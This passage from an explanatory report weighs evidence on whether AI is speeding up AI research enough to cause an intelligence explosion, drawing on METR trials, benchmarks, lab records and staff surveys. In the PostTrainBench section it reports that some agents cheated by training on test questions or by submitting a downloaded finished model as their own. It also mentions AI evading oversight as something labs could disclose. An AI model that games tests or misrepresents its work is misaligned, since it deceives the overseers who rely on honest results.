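The remaining quantity, u, is the increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that value, one extra point raises research effort by 15 percent, which eventually raises efficiency by 15 percent and produces one more point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

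To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI let them get four times as much done. The average gain per point is therefore

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent. One extra point then leads to only 0.56 of a further point, which leads to 0.32, and the effect dies out. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a nearly twelvefold uplift.

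Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold uplift would mean 4 percent per point. Even if staff did get four times as much done, total research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs compute. If staff account for a third of the budget and σ is 1, total effort would rise by a factor of about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

But averaging over 16 points hides any recent increase in the gain per point. If the uplift was 1.5-fold after the first eight points and rose to fourfold over the next eight, the recent gain was 12 percent per point. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it was 17 percent per point, which is enough. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

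The growth of efficiency makes the largest difference. The table keeps their other assumptions, including the tripling of research effort each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Gain needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 23% | 38-fold |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.00 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 9% | 4.5-fold |
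| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 2.10 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

If the true uplift is fourfold, the conclusion changes once efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year, which is well within Ho's range. If it is twofold, efficiency would have to grow nearly 50-fold a year, the very top of that range. A given rate of efficiency growth would also imply a lower r if research effort were growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows tenfold a year and efficiency does too, r returns to 1 and the threshold to 15 percent.

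A second method uses a company's research budget instead of staff surveys. If the company divides that budget sensibly, a 1 percent increase in AI labor should raise research effort by 1 percent times the share of the budget spent on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite older data suggesting that one ECI point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies of a model. At the upper end, a company would pass the 15 percent threshold only if running AI took up about half of its research budget. At the lower end, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, between a quarter and a half of the budget would be enough. No lab has published how much of its research budget goes to running AI.

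## Controlled tests: how well AI does AI research

Outsiders can't see how much of a lab's budget goes to running AI, but they can give AI and people the same research task and compare the results. This avoids the main weakness of staff surveys, which ask people to guess how much they would have done without AI. But a task small enough for such a test may not resemble the work of a large lab.

### Trials with software developers

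The best-known trial found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. Between February and June 2025, METR asked them to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, involving 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't prove that AI helped.

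METR thinks it probably did, and that the trial missed much of the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic users stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

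Suppose AI shortens a developer's eight five-hour tasks by 5 percent and cuts a ninth task from 20 hours to two. The total falls from 60 hours to 40, a saving of one third. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5 percent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated that AI sped up work by 6 percent overall and by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The tasks developers held back were probably of this kind, so the true average is likely above 6 percent, but the data can't show how far above. Neither trial is direct evidence about AI research, since the developers were maintaining ordinary software.

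### Speeding up and training models

On RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research engineering tasks, AI agents beat people when both had a small budget and lost when both had a large one. In July, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon to measure this crossover. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, and on smaller budgets the agent achieves more.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that a further 1 percent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500.

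Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running the model. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The expenditure horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's final speed-up was about 1.5 percent, which people would have achieved for about $3,750.

These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1 percent improvement by humans costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR probably underestimated the human cost, because it left out most of the time people spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor put that time at about 500 hours over a year. But the contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and would have accepted changes accounting for only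 about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's.

Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR explains this with a comparison to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement finds those quickly, like a picker who can reach only part of the tree, so a second run adds little. People are slower but can find more kinds of improvement.

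It is less clear that people's recent ideas have been deeper. In April, METR (2026) found that four of the contest's 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and that none of these involved a deep new idea. But the four looked much like other recent records. One agent also discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

The speedrun covers only the first stage of training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests the next stage, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant. It gave agents a small base model and ten hours on a single H100 to improve the model's score on one of seven tests. In March, the models trained by the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent. The base models averaged 7.5 percent without this training, and their developers' finished versions averaged 51.1 percent.

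Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 percent for a team of agents that first consults a library of research papers. The best system therefore closed 36 percent of the gap between the untrained and finished models in March and 72 percent in November. The paper did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows its average scores by subject.

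| Test | Untrained models | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 7.5 | 29.2 |

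The comparison with the developers is unequal. The developers used thousands of hours of computing, but they had to make each model good at many things, while an agent trains a model for a single test. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. An AI judge checks for cheating and assigns the untrained model's score to any run it catches.

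### Choosing experiments

Most of these tests mix skill at choosing experiments with skill at carrying them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included selecting training data, training language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU.

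Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, did the same tasks with the same coding AI. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it very likely beat the experts on these tasks, though perhaps only narrowly. An attempt by the model cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

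The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the quality of their results after the full 40 hours has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be real because progress on a task slows as the hours pass. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a slightly better model may reach the same result in half the time. The saving is valuable to a lab short of chips, but it doesn't mean that the model's ideas are twice as good.

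Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, and most of those combined known methods, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. The best experts were better at accounting for chance. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

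### Judging ideas and solving research problems

In every TasteVal task, someone else has already chosen the problem. Choosing what to work on is harder to test, because researchers seldom try the alternatives they reject. Anthropic compared the next steps that Claude proposed in real research sessions with the ones the human researchers chose. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that an earlier Claude model's choice won about half the time and Claude Mythos's about 60 percent of the time. Even winning half the time would mean that the model chose as well as the staff did. But unless someone carries out both steps, the comparison shows only which one a judge thinks is better.

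Anthropic's TASTE test gives a much less favorable result. A model picks the better of two AI safety research proposals, and the test compares its choice with the view of experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the test's answers 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time at its highest effort setting and 48 percent at a low one.

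However, TASTE has only 92 pairs of proposals. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so even the higher score is hard to distinguish from guessing. The researchers' own first opinions also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Their opinions became more consistent after discussion, but the models had no discussion. The test is good evidence that models don't yet share experts' preferences, but weaker evidence that the models' judgment is worse, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

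GPT-6's failures on OpenAI's debugging problems are clearer evidence of a gap, since experienced researchers can solve those problems. But Chan and colleagues say only that the model fails "some" of them, which could mean a few or most. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate AI research as a whole.

### Why quick feedback matters

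AI has generally done best where it can check its results within minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol trained models that were better at calling software functions than the ones the developers had trained, and a program can immediately check whether such a call is correct. It did much worse at training models to write stories, whose quality no program can reliably assess. Scoring a solution in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes.

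Quick checks make it easier to train a model, and they also let the model try many solutions to a new problem and keep the best. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in the speedrun. Even a researcher with mediocre judgment will eventually find some improvements if each attempt is scored quickly and accurately.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried the version with hidden scoring, so they might have done worse on it too. Evidence from software is similar. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders consider the work as a whole. Another METR study, listed in METR's *Notes*, found that project maintainers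 would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass automated tests.

Quick feedback is not always enough for AI to do research well. Answers to competition mathematics problems are easy to check, but models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about a quarter as high on them as the developers' versions. Ten hours on one chip may be too little for any researcher to teach a small model difficult mathematics.

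AI researchers get feedback much faster from small models than from large ones. An agent can test a change to the speedrun in two minutes, but METR notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether a new method works in its largest models. Some methods do carry over, such as Muon, a training technique invented for the speedrun and now used to train large models such as Kimi K2. If few other methods carry over, agents will have their largest advantage in small-model experiments that do little to improve the next large model.

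### What evidence of an explosion would look like

AI is a useful tool if people get more done with it than without it. Cunningham and colleagues consider research automatable only if AI alone can make improvements at least as good as people's for the same cost. In METR's terms, such an agent would have no expenditure horizon, because people would never overtake it, however much the lab spent. A test of this should start from a program that earlier agents have already improved, since otherwise the agent may only be making the easy improvements.

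Even this would not show that progress would accelerate. In all the tests above, an AI does one round of research, and the model it improves never takes over the work. A more direct experiment would have each improved model carry out the next round on the same chips. Efficiency gains of 10, 12 and 15 percent over three rounds of equal length would mean that progress was accelerating, while gains of 10, 6 and 3 percent would mean that AI was useful but its gains were running out. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with larger models.

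TasteVal does allow a rough comparison with the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to make research about 15 percent more productive. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points since December 2025, and

ln(2) / 4.6 ≈ 0.15

or 15 percent per point, almost exactly the threshold. The confidence interval runs from about 8 to 22 percent.

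This comparison probably overstates how close the loop is to sustaining itself. The multiplier applies only to the computing used for experiments. If that computing makes up two thirds of a lab's research budget, and staff can partly replace it as in Ho and Whitfill's middle case, the 15 percent falls to 10. Most of the rise also came while models were still worse than the experts. A lab with good researchers gains little when a model's multiplier goes from 0.2 to 0.4, because those researchers would still choose the experiments.

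When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgment alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment improves as quickly in a large lab as it did in eight small tasks. Future models will test the trend better because they will start above the experts' level, where each further doubling would give a lab research judgment that its own staff could not provide.

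## Company records and staff reports: how much AI speeds up the labs

The labs can observe how much AI speeds up their research, because their staff and AI already work together on full-sized models. Outside tests give only indirect evidence of this. The labs publish some of their records, but these mostly cover how much work AI does, and it is harder to tell from them how much faster the research is going.

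### Code, supervision and computing power

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detail. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

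The share of code written by AI depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90 percent or more, including scripts and experiments. Redwood Research's earlier *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put it at about half of merged code, but probably closer to 90 percent of all code that was of any use.

Anthropic's two figures are hard to reconcile. If an engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 percent of them, the other 20 percent is still 1.6 times everything the engineer merged that year. People who have mostly stopped typing code are unlikely to be writing more of it by hand. Anthropic's method probably misses some of Claude's code, and other software probably generates some of the rest, as the company explains in a footnote.

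Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI's best-known figure, the 100-fold rise in AI coding's share of research compute, also covers about half a year. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, AI coding must have started at 1 percent of that compute or less. The figure also measures OpenAI's use of AI, and a company can use a lot of AI without learning much from it.

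More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress either. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its former level, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work, so it didn't save the company four years.

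Even when AI speeds up necessary work, the rest of the project takes as long as before. Suppose a project takes 20 days, half of them spent coding, and coding becomes ten times faster. The coding now takes one day and everything else still takes ten, so the project takes 11 days and is only about 1.8 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the share of time that AI affects and k is how many times faster that part becomes. To make a project four times as fast, AI would have to speed up 83 percent of the work tenfold.

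Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, so people still have a lot to check.

Choosing what to do next may be harder to speed up than reviewing code. In Anthropic's comparison of next steps, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, a judge that was also a Claude model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

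### What staff say about their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what it would have been without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The figures differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken days to make by hand, but the project may hardly need it.

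METR asked about value in three ways, including how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR repeated one question for different dates, and the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

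The survey does not directly test Anthropic's fourfold figure, because its questions were different and few of the respondents would have had early access to Mythos Preview. METR received replies from only about 2 percent of the people it emailed, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

Respondents in both surveys probably overstated their gains. They had to imagine how a month of work would have gone without AI, and they may have counted things they would never have made by hand. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public results of two, and was confident that both had overstated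 the gain.

In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It recommended asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data between August and October, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) made the broader claim that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Much of the evidence comes from tasks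 with clear answers, the kind AI handles best.

The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase over the baseline of 1 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. This is consistent with the 1.7-fold effect that Lifland and colleagues used to move their AGI forecast. The forecast therefore depends on a guess about causes as well as a measurement.

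Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

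Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August report, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

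Such a small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company may want to look fast to investors and to stay just under its own safety limit, so its choice of words is weak evidence either way.

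### How much AI must help to double the pace

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra notes that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 has to become 0.5 + 1.5.

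If labor and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes about four to nine times as much. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before.

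Anthropic staff have informally reported that internal models now let them do about 12 times as much, and Cotra notes how well this matches the estimate that a tenfold uplift is required. But other estimates of the required uplift differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five, while Anthropic had estimated it at roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40 using the fourfold survey figure. The match between ten and 12 could easily be a coincidence, and even a perfectly accurate staff survey would not show the pace of progress unless researchers could agree on how to convert uplift into pace.

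### More computing as a rival explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in research compute, which labs use for experiments, reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. One version of the argument uses the formula

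pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labor and research compute both double from their usual levels, the pace doubles. If only labor doubles, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the extra labor alone would produce less than half of the speed-up.

AI may still have indirectly caused the rest of the acceleration. When it makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has good reason to buy more compute. The distinction between AI's direct effect and its effect through compute matters for the intelligence-explosion argument, because a lab with a fixed stock of chips would get the extra labor without the extra experiments. It also matters for policy, since limits on research compute would slow progress more if compute had caused much of the acceleration.

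### Whether the ECI shows an acceleration

The public ECI did start rising faster, but the clearest change came too early for AI systems doing research to have caused it, since coding agents were still weak in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024. Three of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined showed an acceleration, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

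OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests that both speed-ups came from training reasoning models, and that Anthropic may have been late to get the full benefit. Each company appears to have sped up once, and the industry as a whole has not become four times as fast.

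This objection is hard to dismiss, because METR also thinks that causes other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. METR argues that AI has since become the main cause, but the evidence for that is redacted. More data could help decide. If Anthropic had a one-time gain from a new training method, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI is increasingly driving the research, that rate should keep increasing, and OpenAI's rate should increase a second time.

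The result also depends on which models analysts include. Using models from every developer, METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. It suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, but outsiders can't test them.

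The choice of starting date matters just as much. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's calculations from around the release of Mythos Preview in April. If the new trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but Opus 4.6 was released only two months before Mythos Preview, and so short a period is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

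Revenue has the same problem as the industry-wide ECI, since growth in the total can speed up even if no company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so most of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total.

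### What researchers conclude about an explosion

Tom Davidson, who helped develop the economic models of these feedback loops, treats faster research and an intelligence explosion as separate questions. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He breaks the loop into three links: better models add research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models.

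Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, but the staff reports don't clearly support this. If uplift rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in early November, while scores rose at about 29 points a year, research labor grew by about 6 percent per point, below the roughly 15 percent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The two uplift figures come from different informal questions, so the comparison is very rough.

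On the second link, Davidson argues that labor has already doubled the pace without being held back by a shortage of compute, and that this rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. But if Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with labor, the speed-up doesn't show what extra labor would achieve without more compute. Davidson himself thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later.

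Researchers were divided before these figures came out. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to progress from coding to doing research on its own, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers were.

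The sample probably leans toward people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many of whom had published or presented work on self-improving AI, and asked participants to recommend others. They also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth. AI progress is already roughly exponential, so some participants may have pictured something less dramatic than continual acceleration.

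Participants also disagreed about whether the public would see it happening. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, mainly to protect a lead over competitors. A fifth expected labs to release them, mainly because labs need revenue to keep investors interested. Participants were split on whether governments should set firm limits, but almost all wanted more transparency.

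### Data the labs could publish

The table lists records that labs could publish and the questions each would help answer. Cunningham and colleagues most want to see the first three.

| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Do returns to research effort exceed 1? |
| Research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI | Did AI or extra compute cause the speed-up? |
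| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Does AI find improvements or mostly write code for them? |
| How researchers divide their time | How much of a project can faster coding shorten? |
| Dates and scores of unreleased models | Is progress still speeding up? |
| Cases in which AI evaded oversight | Are people still in control of the research? |

Labs would have to measure these the same way every few months, because a single figure can't show a trend. They could also report when each new method first worked. Otherwise, a lab that released its models more quickly might appear to be doing faster research. Percentages and growth rates reveal less to competitors than the methods do, though a detailed breakdown of spending could still show what a lab considers promising.

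None of these records would show what staff could have done without AI. METR suggests taking AI away from randomly chosen survey participants for a month to test how much they really value it. A lab could do the same with whole teams and compare their research with that of teams that kept AI. That would be expensive, and the more AI helps, the more research the lab would lose during the month.
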